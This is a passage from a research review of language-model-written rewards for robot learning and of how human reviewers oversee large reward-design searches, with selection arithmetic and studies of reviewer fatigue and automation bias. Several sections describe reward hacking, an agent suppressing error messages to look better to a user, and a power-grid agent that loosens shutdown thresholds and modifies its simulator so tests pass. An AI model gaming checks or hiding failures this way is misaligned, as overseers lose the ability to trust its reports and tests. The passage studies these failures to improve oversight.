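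One user asked the robot to push a ball to a spot beside a bin instead of picking it up. The user chose a policy that pushed the ball gently and ineffectively and had a success rate of zero. The policies with high success rates picked the ball up. The reward penalised opening the gripper, but the success bonus outweighed the penalty. An expert checking the code would have found a term for each part of the request, but the problem was the terms' relative sizes.

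In other cases the model largely ignored an unusually worded request and returned almost the same reward as before. The policy then achieved a high success rate by the reward's definition of success. A reader could catch this quickly by comparing the request with the code change, but someone looking only at the success rate would see nothing wrong. Users picked the policy with the highest success rate only 66% of the time.

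### Typical faults in generated rewards

Wang and colleagues found two recurring faults in the rewards that Claude Haiku 4.5, a small 2025 model, wrote for grid puzzles. In the first, which they call reward flooding, small bonuses at every step outweigh the reward for finishing, as with the agent that walked in circles. In the second, the code didn't match the environment, for example because it used the wrong number for an action or tried to read information that didn't exist. A rarer problem was a bonus too small to guide the agent.

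Automatic checks can deal with many of the misunderstandings. When the prompt fully described every action and variable, all the generated rewards passed a check for invalid actions and undocumented information. But such a check only confirms that a variable exists, and the reader still has to know what it measures. When a ROSETTA user found the robot too fast, the model wrote code that calculated a speed from three entries in a list and subtracted 0.5 whenever it exceeded 0.02. The simulator's documentation lists those entries as velocity, so the code was right. Eureka's jumping penalty also took its measurements from a list, but it used the wrong entries. The two look equally plausible to a reader without the documentation.

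A reader also needs to know the task. In *Residual Reward Models*, a language model wrote a reward for a simulated walking robot and correctly chose to measure forward speed, upright posture and height. But the reward penalised walking faster than 1 metre per second or standing taller than 1.2 metres, although neither was a mistake in this task. The team found that this reward encouraged the robot not to walk. A reader who checked only whether it measured the right quantities would have approved it.

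Plausible rewards can also be worse than no extra reward. In a puzzle where the agent must get past lava, it succeeded 64% of the time without extra rewards and 38% of the time with rewards the model wrote in one attempt. On the key-and-door puzzle, rewards written this way raised average success from 2% to 58%, but results varied hugely between attempts.

To find the source of that variation, Wang and colleagues trained agents several times on each of several rewards. They attributed about 96% of the variation to differences between the rewards, although the uncertainty interval is 66% to 100%. So on this puzzle, someone who could tell a good reward from a bad one by reading it would remove most of the risk. On continuous robot-control tasks, luck in training and unexplained variation had the larger estimated shares, so even someone who judged the rewards perfectly could predict less of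 the result.

The team also tried to detect faults from training figures. One rule raised an alarm if the agent collected a lot of reward but rarely solved the task. It caught flooding, but also raised false alarms on rewards that were working. On one puzzle, average success rose from 71% to 100% when the team removed the rule, though with only three runs of each version. These alarms can help a reviewer decide where to look, but acting on them automatically can spoil a good reward.

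Prompts that named common faults gave the model a clearer benefit. On a harder puzzle, revisions based only on training figures led to a success rate of 11.5%. Adding a fixed list of typical faults raised this to 70.7%, and adding specific warnings raised it to 86.7%, although the second increase could be due to chance. A later comparison included stronger models, such as Claude Opus 5, and provided the same list on the first attempt. In that comparison, revision brought no statistically reliable gain. The list might also help human reviewers, but the experiments gave it only to language models.

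### Explanations in plain language

Most people affected by a robot's reward cannot read code, so a plain-language explanation would be the obvious way to involve them. Several systems already produce something like this. The Gran Turismo loop describes its reward in English before writing the code, ROSETTA writes a plan in stages, and one option in BIRD has the model state the intent behind each reward. These texts are meant to help the model write better code, and the teams did not test whether the texts help people predict what a policy will do.

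An explanation is useful for oversight only if it matches the code. ROSETTA's experts rated that match at about 85% on short tasks and 83% on longer ones, so someone who read only the plan would sometimes approve a reward that differs from the one described. In Eureka's throwing task, GPT-4 described the opposite of the change it had made.

An accurate explanation can also make a fault look deliberate. In one ROSETTA sequence, the code for picking up an apple set the gripper's target 0.1 above the apple's centre, although the gripper was supposed to close at the centre. A comment described the target as "slightly above the apple to approach from above", which is how a person might pick up an apple. The robot learned the task anyway, partly by luck, and the video showed it putting two objects in a drawer and closing the drawer. The next reward kept the offset, and the robot repeatedly reached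 for the apple without lowering its gripper far enough. The success rate was zero.

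## How a person's influence changes as rounds and candidates multiply

A reviewer who judges single policies well may still have little influence over a search that trains hundreds of them. The Gran Turismo team compared one trained candidate per round with five, but no published experiment has raised the number to hundreds and measured how much a person could still change. This section therefore uses mostly arithmetic on the published set-ups, along with simple models whose assumptions are open to question.

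### How much of a search people see

In ICPL, people see everything. With $N$ rounds of $K$ candidates, the number of comparisons they make is

$$Q = 2N(K-1) - 1$$

or 49 for ICPL's five rounds of six. With 16 candidates per round, as in Eureka, the person would make 149 comparisons. With 1,000, they would make 9,989, which is about four working weeks at a minute each.

The table compares one complete search in each of the three loops that involve people.

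| Loop | Rewards generated | Policies trained | Policies people watch | What people contribute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICPL | 30 | 30 | 30 | 49 comparisons |
| Gran Turismo | 40 | 20 | at most 4 | at most 4 comments |
| REvolve | 112 | 112 | 112 | 1,400 comparisons and ticked boxes |

In a Gran Turismo run, the person watches only the agent the model judge picks as the winner of each round, so they see at most a fifth of the trained agents. If the loop trained 100 agents per round instead of five, the person would do the same amount of work but see only 1% of the agents, and nothing on their screen would show the change.

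Ma and colleagues at Sony AI kept the person's part small to save human effort. REvolve's figures show how large that effort can be.

### Viewing time and training time

Each of REvolve's 1,400 judgments involves two clips of 30 to 40 seconds. Watching both clips once takes 60 to 80 seconds, or between 23 and 31 hours for all 1,400 judgments. The actual total must be higher, since evaluators also tick boxes and may replay a clip.

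For the driving task, the 200 judgments in each generation take roughly four hours, compared with about 50 hours of training. This adds only about 8% to the training time, so a team saves very little time by leaving people out. With ten evaluators sharing the work, each spends less than half an hour per generation.

Now suppose that training becomes 100 times faster. A generation trains in half an hour, but the viewing still takes four hours. If one person does all the viewing, the round shrinks from 54 hours to 4.5, so the loop becomes only 12 times faster. Ten evaluators working in parallel could just about keep up, but they would have to start a new round of viewing every hour. A team that wanted the rest of the speed-up would have to reduce the viewing.

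The team could also use the extra speed to train more candidates. In the original 50 hours, it could now train 1,600 policies per generation instead of 16. Giving each policy the same attention as before would take 400 hours of viewing, or 40 hours for each of the ten evaluators. If viewing stayed at four hours in total, the evaluators would watch 400 clips, so at least three quarters of the policies would go unseen.

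Agents already train much faster on some tasks than on REvolve's driving task. Yu and colleagues ran a full ICPL experiment on one machine in less than a day, whereas seven generations on the driving task take about 350 hours on 16 processors. Much of that difference comes from the task, because the driving agent learns from camera images.

Later rounds also bring smaller improvements for the same amount of human viewing. Hazra and colleagues report that improvements shrank with each generation and levelled off by the fifth. The last two generations, which account for 400 of the 1,400 judgments, therefore changed little. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* also found that extra rounds helped less and less in searches without people.

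### How much one response can convey

Viewing time measures what people put in. Information theory limits how much of it can reach the model, since a choice among $n$ options conveys $\log_2 n$ bits if all are equally likely and less otherwise.

An ICPL volunteer who picks the best and worst of six videos has $6 \times 5 = 30$ possible answers, so each round conveys at most $\log_2 30 \approx 4.9$ bits. Five rounds and the final choice among five winners convey at most 27 bits in total. Showing the volunteer 1,000 videos per round, 167 times as many, would raise the limit per round only about fourfold, to 19.9 bits.

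REvolve's evaluators can answer "first", "second" or "tie", so each judgment provides at most 1.6 bits and the whole search at most about 2,200 bits, not counting the boxes they tick. The true figure is lower because evaluators who agree mostly repeat the same information.

Votes can only rank the candidates shown, so if all six policies press a button too hard, no vote can convey that force matters, whereas a written comment can say so directly. A ten-word comment drawn from a 1,000-word vocabulary could take $1{,}000^{10}$ forms, so it could carry up to about 100 bits. Real comments carry far less, since words are predictable and much of a comment may have no bearing on the reward. But a comment can ask for something that no candidate has done, as when the Text2Reward user asked the Ant to lie the other way up.

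Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) show in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* that if a designer sends a message of $k$ bits about what they want, a reward built from that message cannot contain more than $k$ bits about it, however cleverly the system uses the message. Under their assumptions, the number of bits a reward must contain before an extremely capable agent can safely maximise it is roughly the number that identify one acceptable outcome, multiplied by the number of acceptable outcomes the designer must describe. The designer must describe fallbacks because any particular outcome may turn out to be impossible, and in a complex environment the total number of bits required is enormous.

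The result assumes that the agent has a perfect model of its environment, which simulated robot arms don't have. It also assumes that the value of one outcome, or one group of similar outcomes, gives no information about the value of others. A language model already contains a lot of information about how people want robots to move. That is probably why ICPL achieves as much as it does with 27 bits, since the volunteers only have to correct what the model gets wrong.

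Someone also has to decide which agents the person sees. Suppose one of five racing agents drives exactly as the person would like, but the judge ranks it second. In the Gran Turismo loop, the person comments on the winner without learning that the other agent exists, so they have to describe in words a style they could have pointed to. The judge's selection can also help the person, because any fault that the judge wrongly rewards is likely to appear in the winner, where the person may notice it. But the person would have to see some of the rejected agents to find out what the judge wrongly ranks low.

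### The best-looking of many candidates

When a loop keeps the candidate that looks best, errors of judgment affect the result in a predictable way. Suppose each candidate has a true quality $T$ and a judged quality $J$. Both follow a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with average 0 and standard deviation 1, and their correlation is $r$. Then

$$T = rJ + \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\varepsilon$$

where $\varepsilon$ is also standard normal and has nothing to do with $J$. The loop picks the highest $J$ among $K$ candidates. Since that choice ignores $\varepsilon$, the average of $\varepsilon$ for the winner is still 0, which leaves

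$$\mathbb{E}[T_{\text{winner}}] = r \, m_K$$

Here $m_K$ is the expected maximum of $K$ standard normal draws. *Calculating the expected range of normal samples* (Cook, 2026) tabulates the expected distance between the highest and lowest draw, which is $2m_K$. For larger pools, *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* (Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues, 2024) gives the approximation $m_K \approx (0.2069 \ln \ln K + 0.942)^4$.

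The table uses BIRD's correlations between human ratings and benchmark scores, which are 0.78 for the Meta-World arm tasks and 0.26 for the humanoid tasks. This treats the benchmark score as the truth. That is doubtful for the humanoids, so 0.26 is best read as an example of a weak judge. BIRD's figures are rank correlations, but converting them would change $r$ by only about 0.01. All values in the table are in standard deviations above the average candidate.

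| Candidates | How good the winner looks | True quality if $r = 0.78$ | True quality if $r = 0.26$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.16 | 0.91 | 0.30 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 1.38 | 0.46 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.96 | 0.65 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 2.53 | 0.84 |

In this model, extra candidates always help, but with a weak judge they mostly raise the winner's apparent quality rather than its true quality. Going from 16 candidates to 1,000 raises the apparent quality of the weak judge's winner by 1.47 and its true quality by 0.38. On average, the better judge picks a better policy from five candidates than the weak judge picks from 1,000. Even with 1,000 candidates, the weak judge has about a one-in-five chance of picking a policy worse than the average candidate.

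*Photons = Tokens* (2026), a paper on the economics of AI, uses the same arithmetic but treats the judged score as true quality plus independent noise. The noise spreads the judged scores out, so only a share $r^2$ of the apparent gain is real, where $r$ is the correlation between judged score and true quality. That share is 61% when $r$ is 0.78 and 7% when $r$ is 0.26.

A fixed correlation is probably too optimistic for later rounds, because the candidates are often variations on one earlier winner. Suppose the judge's errors stay the same size, but the candidates' true quality varies only half as much as in the first round. A correlation of 0.78 then falls to 0.53, and choosing among 16 candidates improves true quality by 0.47 instead of 1.38. Errors can also grow, as in BIRD, where the model judge's average error almost doubled on high-scoring policies.

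The same model applies to a person who only approves or rejects the winner. Suppose they see what the judge sees and approve any policy that looks at least one standard deviation better than average, a standard that 16% of candidates meet. The chance that the best-looking of $K$ candidates meets it is $1 - 0.841^K$, which is 58% for five candidates and 94% for 16. With 1,000 candidates, approval is practically certain.

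The person may look as carefully as ever and would still reject a policy that looked poor, so they are not strictly rubber-stamping. But the loop no longer shows them such policies, so their approval is certain before the video starts. To keep the review meaningful, they would have to raise their standard as the pool of candidates grows, which they can do only if they know how many the loop has tried.

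### Rare exploits and heavy-tailed errors

Very large errors are almost impossible under a bell curve, but reward hacking can produce them. This is the usual setting for Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small example involving a language model, in which a generator produces three kinds of output. The same situation could arise in a search for rewards.

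| Output | How often | True quality | Judged quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| Mediocre | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| Hack | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

The judge picks the hack whenever it appears among the candidates. Anyone who tested the judge on ordinary output would still be satisfied with it, because judged and true quality correlate at 0.88 across everything the generator produces, higher than on any of BIRD's four benchmarks. The next table shows what happens when a loop keeps the output the judge rates highest out of $K$.

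| Candidates | Chance that the hack wins | Average true quality of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.74 |
| 5 | 10% | 0.84 |
| 16 | 28% | 0.76 |
| 100 | 87% | 0.47 |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | 0.40 |

Selecting among candidates helps up to four or five candidates. After that, each extra candidate mainly adds another chance for the hack to appear, and by 100 candidates the loop does worse than if it had taken its first output.

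Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove a more general result. They treat the judged score as true value plus an independent error, and keep only candidates whose score exceeds a threshold that rises without limit. If the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme errors are much more common than under a bell curve, and true value is not, the average true value of the remaining candidates falls back to the average for all candidates. If the error has sufficiently light tails and true value has no upper limit, the remaining candidates keep getting better. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) also describes a worse case, in which further selection lowers true quality, as in the example with the hack.

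Nobody has measured which case applies to reward design. Kwa and his co-authors tested two reward models for language models and found scores that looked roughly normally distributed, which suggests light-tailed errors. Their proofs for selection assume that errors are independent of quality, but they warn that this is probably untrue in practice. BIRD's humanoid clips don't show which case applies, because nearly all of them looked unnatural, whatever their score.

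*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) gives a more encouraging result for the strategy of generating $n$ outputs and keeping the best. For a broad class of heavy-tailed rewards, this strategy does not cause the severe failure that training directly on the reward can cause. Keeping the best of 16 only moderately favours outputs that the judge overrates. But a reward design loop repeats this selection every round, starting from the last winner, so the effect builds up.

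### When people see only part of what happened

In the models so far, the judge's errors are random. If a person sees only part of what a policy does, some errors are systematic, and a policy can benefit from them. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses this case for training on human choices between runs.

In their model, the person fills in what they can't see with a belief about what probably happened, and judges each run by its expected value under that belief. Every policy therefore has a true value and an apparent value. Given enough choices, the training favours the policy with the highest apparent value. If this policy is not truly the best, and the truly best one doesn't look best, Lang and colleagues prove that the best-looking policy shows at least one of two faults:

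- Deceptive inflation, where the person overestimates the policy more than they would overestimate the truly best one, and it looks better than that policy.
- Overjustification, where the person underestimates the policy less than they would underestimate the truly best one, but the policy gives up real value to achieve this.

Neither definition requires the policy to intend anything. The proof assumes that the same events always look the same to the person.

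In one example of deceptive inflation, an agent installs software and can suppress error messages, and the user sees only a log. Suppose, using points invented for illustration, that the installation works half the time, success is worth 6 and failure is worth −5. Suppressing messages subtracts 1 point because it leaves the user with no record of what went wrong. Working openly is then worth $0.5 \times 6 - 0.5 \times 5 = 0.5$ on average, and suppressing errors is worth −0.5.

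The user takes a success message at face value. When the log is empty, they think there is a 10% chance that it hides a failure, worth −6, and a 90% chance that the agent never tried, worth 0. They therefore value an empty log at −0.6, and suppressing errors appears to them to be worth $0.5 \times 6 - 0.5 \times 0.6 = 2.7$. The honest agent would look better only if the user thought an empty log had a more than 83% chance of hiding a failure.

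Overjustification comes from a user's suspicion. Suppose a package installs silently when all goes well, and a suspicious user assumes that silence means the agent skipped it. The agent is then rated higher if it prints a long log, even though the user would rather not read it. Lang and colleagues compare this to a PhD student who spends the weekly meeting explaining last week's work and leaves no time to discuss what to do next.

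The theorem concerns the policy that looks best of all possible policies. A loop that tries six candidates is unlikely to find that policy, but trying thousands over many rounds brings it closer, and so closer to the conditions under which the theorem guarantees a fault.

Collecting more judgments of the same kind doesn't solve the problem. In the installation example, a successful run looks the same whether or not the agent suppressed errors, so no number of comparisons can reveal how the user would value the difference. Likewise, REvolve's 1,400 comparisons could not provide information about a quantity that none of the clips showed.

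Lang and colleagues also tried giving the learning system information about what the person could and couldn't see. In three of four very small test cases, the system then found the truly best behaviour, which ordinary training had not. This method requires an accurate model of the person's beliefs, which would be hard to get for a real reviewer. They mention a more practical option: combining many partial views, which are easy to collect, with a few complete ones, which are harder to collect.

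### Setting criteria and checking samples

A team could object that people don't need to see every candidate as long as they set the criteria and check some samples, as auditors and factory inspectors do. The arithmetic partly supports this. A criterion such as a limit on contact force rejects offending policies as easily from a pool of 1,000 as from 16, whereas a single vote has less effect as the pool grows.

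The number of samples needed does not depend on the size of the pool either. If a share $f$ of the candidates has a fault, and the reviewer always recognises it, then $n$ randomly chosen candidates include at least one faulty policy with probability

$$1 - (1-f)^n$$

A reviewer who samples 20 candidates has an 88% chance of seeing a fault that affects 10% of them, but only an 18% chance of seeing one that affects 1%. The reviewer would need about 300 samples to have a 95% chance of seeing the rarer fault. These figures are the same whether the loop trained 10,000 policies or a million.

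The Gran Turismo result also supports the objection. A person who saw at most four agents per run could still keep all ten final agents within the limits on collisions and leaving the track, although those faults are easy to see.

A serious weakness of random samples is that the team doesn't deploy a random candidate. In the example with the hack, 20 random outputs have a two-in-three chance of containing no hack, yet the hack is almost certain to win among 1,000. The winner needs its own inspection because it is the candidate most likely to have benefited from the judge's mistakes.

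It also helps to look beyond the winner. Suppose the weak judge, with a correlation of 0.26, ranks 1,000 candidates, and a person measures the true quality of its top 20. Those 20 have an average judged quality of about 2.4 and so an average true quality of about 0.6. Their true quality still varies almost as much as in the whole pool, and the best of 20 draws lies about 1.9 standard deviations above the average. The person therefore finds a policy with a true quality of about 2.4, compared with 0.84 for the judge's own winner. By examining 2% of the candidates, the person does almost as well as the better judge in the table did with all 1,000.

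The gain depends on the person making different errors from the judge. If the person watches the same video and makes the same mistakes, they choose the judge's winner and the result is 0.84 again. If the judge misjudges force, a force reading for 20 policies is therefore more useful than video of all 1,000.

Criteria have a different weakness. Marklund and colleagues note that a designer can usually patch a reward against a failure once someone has identified it, but there are too many possible failures to list in advance. In their example, an agent maintains the software for a power grid and is rewarded for fewer outages and for passing tests in a simulator. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the thresholds that trigger them, then modifies the simulator so that the code still passes. Both criteria looked sensible, and a rule against either trick would have been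 easy to write if someone had thought of it. Checking samples therefore also helps people discover missing criteria.

When a team cannot check well, it can limit the search instead. Marklund and colleagues prove, under mild conditions, that even a tiny amount of information about what the designer wants can yield a reward that improves on the starting point, as long as the agent does not optimise it too hard. Similarly, in the example with the hack, a loop with no other check does best if it stops at four or five candidates. If a reviewer recognised the hack every time and could send the runner-up forward instead, the loop could try 1,000 candidates and still finish with a good output. The reviewer would need the power to reject a winner, which the Gran Turismo algorithm does not give them.

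## How reviewers behave over many rounds

The calculations above assume a reviewer who judges as well in the last round as in the first. The published loops with human reviewers can't show whether this is true, because they ran for about two to seven rounds and none of the teams reported whether reviewers noticed more or fewer faults as the search went on. No study appears to have followed the same reviewers through a long reward design loop.

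The closest study is a five-round experiment on robot gestures. In *Generating Natural and Expressive Robot Gestures through Iterative Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Salim and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4.1 wrote short programs that moved a humanoid robot called Pepper while it spoke. The programs controlled the robot directly, without reward functions. In each round, 50 people watched 20 videos each, rated the gestures and could add comments. The team then fine-tuned the model on the ratings and added a summary of the comments to its prompt. Ratings rose most in the second round, then slipped and later recovered.

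Every round used 50 new people, so reviewers didn't get tired of the task or used to the robot, but they also couldn't see what had been lost since earlier rounds. After some viewers objected to the arm movements, the model largely dropped them, and by the fifth round the gestures were less varied. Without the earlier feedback in its prompt, the final model used the same four or five gestures for everything. A viewer who had seen all five rounds might have complained about this, much as the person in Eureka's running experiment noticed that a penalty was missing.

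Research on human oversight in general has the same gap. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), experts checked an AI system's grading of tests only briefly, at the start of a workshop, and the paper calls for longer studies of people who do such work regularly. The best substitutes for such studies are older experiments with interactive evolution, laboratory studies of people checking machine advice, and records of programmers supervising coding agents.

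### Tired users in interactive evolution

In interactive evolutionary computation, a program produces a set of candidates, such as pictures, melodies or robot movements. A person rates them or picks favourites, and the program recombines and alters the favourites to make the next set, or generation. The person's judgments serve as the fitness score. REvolve works the same way, with GPT-4 doing the recombining.

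Takagi (2001), in *Interactive Evolutionary Computation*, reviewed about 250 papers and called human fatigue the biggest remaining problem. Users could usually manage at most 10 or 20 generations. Each generation also had to be small, because people can only compare as many candidates as fit on a screen or in their memory. Films and sounds were more tiring than pictures, since the user had to compare the one playing with others from memory. Videos of trained policies have the same drawback.

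Takagi adds that many tasks don't need a long search. Someone looking for a result they like has many acceptable options, because results they can't tell apart are equally good to them. This is reassuring for a team that wants a natural gait, but much less so for one that wants to avoid a painful grip, because two policies that look the same to the viewer can apply different amounts of force.

Rating on a scale of five or seven levels instead of 100 significantly reduced fatigue. In simulations, the coarser ratings noticeably slowed the search only after tens or hundreds of generations, which few users reach. In tests with sounds, an interface worked significantly better when it marked the best candidate so far and let users replay it at any time than when users had to remember it. A reward design loop could do the same by always showing the last winner next to the new candidate.

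Knockout tournaments also help, because choosing between two videos is less tiring than scoring each one. ICPL uses this approach to find the best of six videos. Only the winner's place is reliable, since a strong candidate may lose to the eventual winner in its first match.

Other researchers tried to reduce the user's work by predicting the user's ratings. In one method that Takagi describes, a program estimated the ratings of 200 candidates from their similarity to ones the user had already rated, and showed the user only the ten with the highest estimates. In another, a user trained a small robot to avoid obstacles, shining a light on its sensors whenever it misbehaved. A program derived rules from these signals, and the search continued without the user.

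Predicted ratings worked better in simulations than with people. One display that sorted candidates by predicted rating did well in simulation but didn't significantly reduce fatigue in a test with users. This may be because people rate candidates relative to others in the same generation. A four out of five in an early generation may describe a much worse candidate than a four in a later one, so old ratings mislead the predictor.

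*Controllable Exploration of a Design Space via Interactive Quality Diversity* (2023) describes tools that update a model of the designer after every choice and let it select candidates for several generations before asking the designer again. This gives the designer less immediate control, and the model may rely too much or too little on their latest choices. In *Human-Adaptive Robot Interaction Using Interactive EC with Human-Machine Hybrid Evaluation* (2008), Suga, Ogata and Sugano had users rate only representative candidates, while a program estimated ratings for the rest. This kept the candidates varied and the users interested, but in the experiments people's preferences changed easily as they interacted with the robot.

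*Deep Interactive Evolution* (2018) instead narrowed the search to one kind of image, such as faces or shoes, so that users would have less to reject. A language model also narrows the search in reward design, since it rarely proposes a completely senseless reward. That may be why loops like ICPL get useful results in five rounds.

These studies mainly measured how tired people felt and how quickly the search improved. Most used tasks such as choosing pictures, which have no hidden faults to find, so they provide little evidence of how many faults a tired reviewer misses.

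### Relying on a machine that is usually right

Even a reviewer who isn't tired can check too little. One reason is automation bias, or relying on a machine's output instead of verifying it. The standard definition, quoted in *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring software, covers two kinds of error: omission errors, in which people miss a problem because the machine failed to detect it, and commission errors, in which they follow wrong advice. A reviewer makes an omission error by approving the scratching robot because its score showed no problem, and a commission error by dropping a better agent because the model judge picked another.

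Complacency, a related term, means checking a machine too rarely and missing a failure as a result. According to *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) treat automation bias and complacency as overlapping problems in which inattention is central. Both tend to increase under heavy workloads.

People can reasonably check a good machine less often, since nobody has time to check everything, but they tend to cut back too far. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* reports that both experts and novices become complacent, especially when a system is highly reliable and does not explain its behaviour. In one experiment it describes, people caught more failures when the machine was less reliable, but still fewer than people who did the task by hand.

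If reward design follows this pattern, the late rounds are the most dangerous, though nobody has tested this prediction. Early policies often fail in obvious ways, which gives reviewers good reason to stay alert. Later policies mostly look good, so reviewers have less reason to search for the remaining faults, even though these are probably harder to see.

The strength of automation bias depends on who is checking. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found it and four that did not. The evidence was weaker among experts doing their usual kind of work. Many of the studies that found it used paid online workers who had no stake or expertise in the cases they judged, so the results may partly reflect people rushing through a job. By this reasoning, a robotics engineer reviewing their own project should do better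 than a paid stranger. REvolve and ICPL, however, relied on evaluators and volunteers from outside the research.

In the largest recent experiment, *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) tested how the task itself affects people's checking. They asked 2,784 people to each check ten suggested carbon emission figures against tables in company reports. The team randomly varied whether the first three suggestions were right or wrong, whether people had to supply the correct figure when they rejected a suggestion, and whether accurate work earned a bonus.

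People who had to correct the errors they flagged accepted more wrong suggestions. This matters for reward design because approval is usually the easiest response. A reviewer who approves a policy is finished, but one who rejects it has to explain what is wrong and wait for another round of training. REvolve's tick boxes probably help, since they make complaining almost as easy as praising.

The bonus had no consistent effect, so too little reward for effort doesn't fully explain careless checking. People's attitudes to AI, which the team had measured a week earlier, predicted accuracy better than age or other demographic factors. Sceptics caught more errors. The team did not assign these attitudes, so the result doesn't mean that making someone sceptical would make them more accurate. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) analyses comments from programmers, who also connect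 scepticism with deeper and more effective review but say it takes longer.

Reviewers are more likely to become complacent without explanations, but Beck and colleagues cite work in which misleading explanations made people perform worse even when the machine's suggestion was correct. *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* suggests that language models may be especially persuasive because a fluent recommendation reduces the effort people put into thinking of an alternative. In Eureka's throwing task, GPT-4's mistaken explanation read as smoothly as a correct one.

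### Months of approving code

Programmers who use AI coding agents review machine-made work for months. As in reward design, an agent proposes code, and a person accepts it, rejects it or asks for changes.

Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people on GitHub, a platform for sharing code, from January to July 2025. Each had reviewed at least ten changes proposed by agents such as Copilot and Devin, and together they had completed 11,429 reviews. The team compared the first tenth of each person's reviews with the last tenth.

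| Measure | First tenth of reviews | Last tenth of reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews that approved the change | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Reviews that asked for corrections | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on the code per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |
| Words of comment per review | 18.6 | 13.5 |

Between the first and second halves of their reviews, 52% of reviewers became more approving, 28% became less so and the rest did not change. The median time between a proposal and its review also rose, from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, probably because proposals waited longer in a queue.

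Yu and colleagues consider three reasons why reviewers may have become more approving: they learned that the agents deserved more trust, they gave in to a growing backlog, or they approved out of habit. The team favours habit because the people who became more approving also cut their comments the most. They argue that reviewers who had simply come to trust the agents would have approved more but inspected just as closely.

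This argument is weaker than it looks. Reviewers mostly comment on things they want changed, so better code would have led to more approvals and fewer comments even if everyone read every line. The team has no measure of code quality, and the companies updated their agents during these months, so the proposed changes could have got better even though they did not get smaller.

Two other checks count against explaining the rise in approval by a general improvement in the code or a general loss of standards. The team found that approval rose with a reviewer's experience and hardly at all with the calendar date. But experience and date increase together for any one reviewer, so their effects are hard to separate. Experienced reviewers may also have learned which tasks to give an agent. Over the same period, approval of changes written by people fell, so reviewers weren't becoming more lenient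 about everything. But programmers may have been keeping the harder work for themselves, which would also lower approval of their changes.

*Beyond Lexical Metrics* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026), a follow-up on the same data, looked for signs of declining effort in the wording of 10,104 comments. It measured the range of vocabulary, how often the comments referred to specific code, and whether they proposed a change. Reviewers wrote fewer comments as they gained experience, but none of these measures declined, and the average comment stayed about 17 words long. Approval rose gradually, without a sudden change that might have warned a team.

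The follow-up also trained a small classifier to tell a reviewer's early comments from later ones. It scored 0.74 on a standard measure of accuracy, while a rule that always answers "late" scored 0.71. So a team could not rely on a reviewer's critiques to tell whether the reviewer had stopped looking carefully.

Anthropic has data on smaller decisions. Its coding agent, Claude Code, originally asked permission before each action, such as running a command. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97% of these requests. When Claude Code instead presented a plan for a whole task, they rejected 39%. People therefore don't approve everything a machine shows them. But they may reject a plan because they prefer a different approach, so the 39% does not measure how well they find mistakes.

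Experience changes both how people supervise and how much they approve. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that users with fewer than 50 sessions let an AI agent work without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while those with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns, compared with 5% for people who had used it around ten times. Anthropic concludes that many users stop approving each step and instead watch for something that needs their attention.

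The figures fit that account, but they don't prove good oversight. Someone who approves each step can refuse at the prompt and has less need to interrupt, so moving to automatic approval would raise interruptions by itself. Only 32% of interruptions supplied a correction or missing technical information, and 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. People with 750 sessions also liked the tool enough to keep using it.

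### What an approval rate leaves out

A high approval rate is often taken as a sign that people have stopped paying attention, but it depends on how much of the work deserves approval. Let $f$ be the share of items with a fault, $d$ the share of faulty items that the reviewer rejects, and $a$ the share of good items that they reject by mistake. The approval rate is then

$$A = 1 - f d - (1-f)\,a$$

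Suppose that 3% of requests are dangerous. A perfect reviewer rejects exactly those, so $d = 1$, $a = 0$ and the approval rate $A$ is 97%. A reviewer who rejects 3% of requests at random, without reading them, also has $A = 97\%$, but $d = a = 0.03$, so this reviewer catches 3% of the dangerous requests.

In these terms, rubber-stamping means $d = a$, which can happen at any approval rate, even a low one. A reviewer who sends back half of all policies at random looks strict but catches only half of the bad ones and also sends back half of the good ones.

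Studies of machine advice have the same problem when they measure how often people agree with the machine, because people who judge well will also agree often with a machine that is usually right. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), an experiment on parole decisions, uses this agreement rate as its measure of automation bias.

The amount of activity is no better as a measure. In interviews for *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), people said they checked an AI system's work more closely when the stakes were high and less closely when they were short of time. One described long, active sessions in which "you do not care what commands or outputs the AI is giving". A reviewer who comments in every round of a reward design loop could likewise be looking only at the result they asked for.

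To measure $d$, researchers have to know which items are faulty, and the simplest way to know is to plant some. Anthropic did this with 1,053 paid testers using Claude Code in a test environment. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. An automatic classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

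The testers also caught the dangerous command about 17% of the time when it appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of the time once they had answered 50 or more requests. The later rate is close to the 3% of ordinary requests that Claude Code's users reject, so by then the danger of the command seems to have made little difference to whether testers rejected it. The comparison is rough because the testers and the ordinary users were different people.

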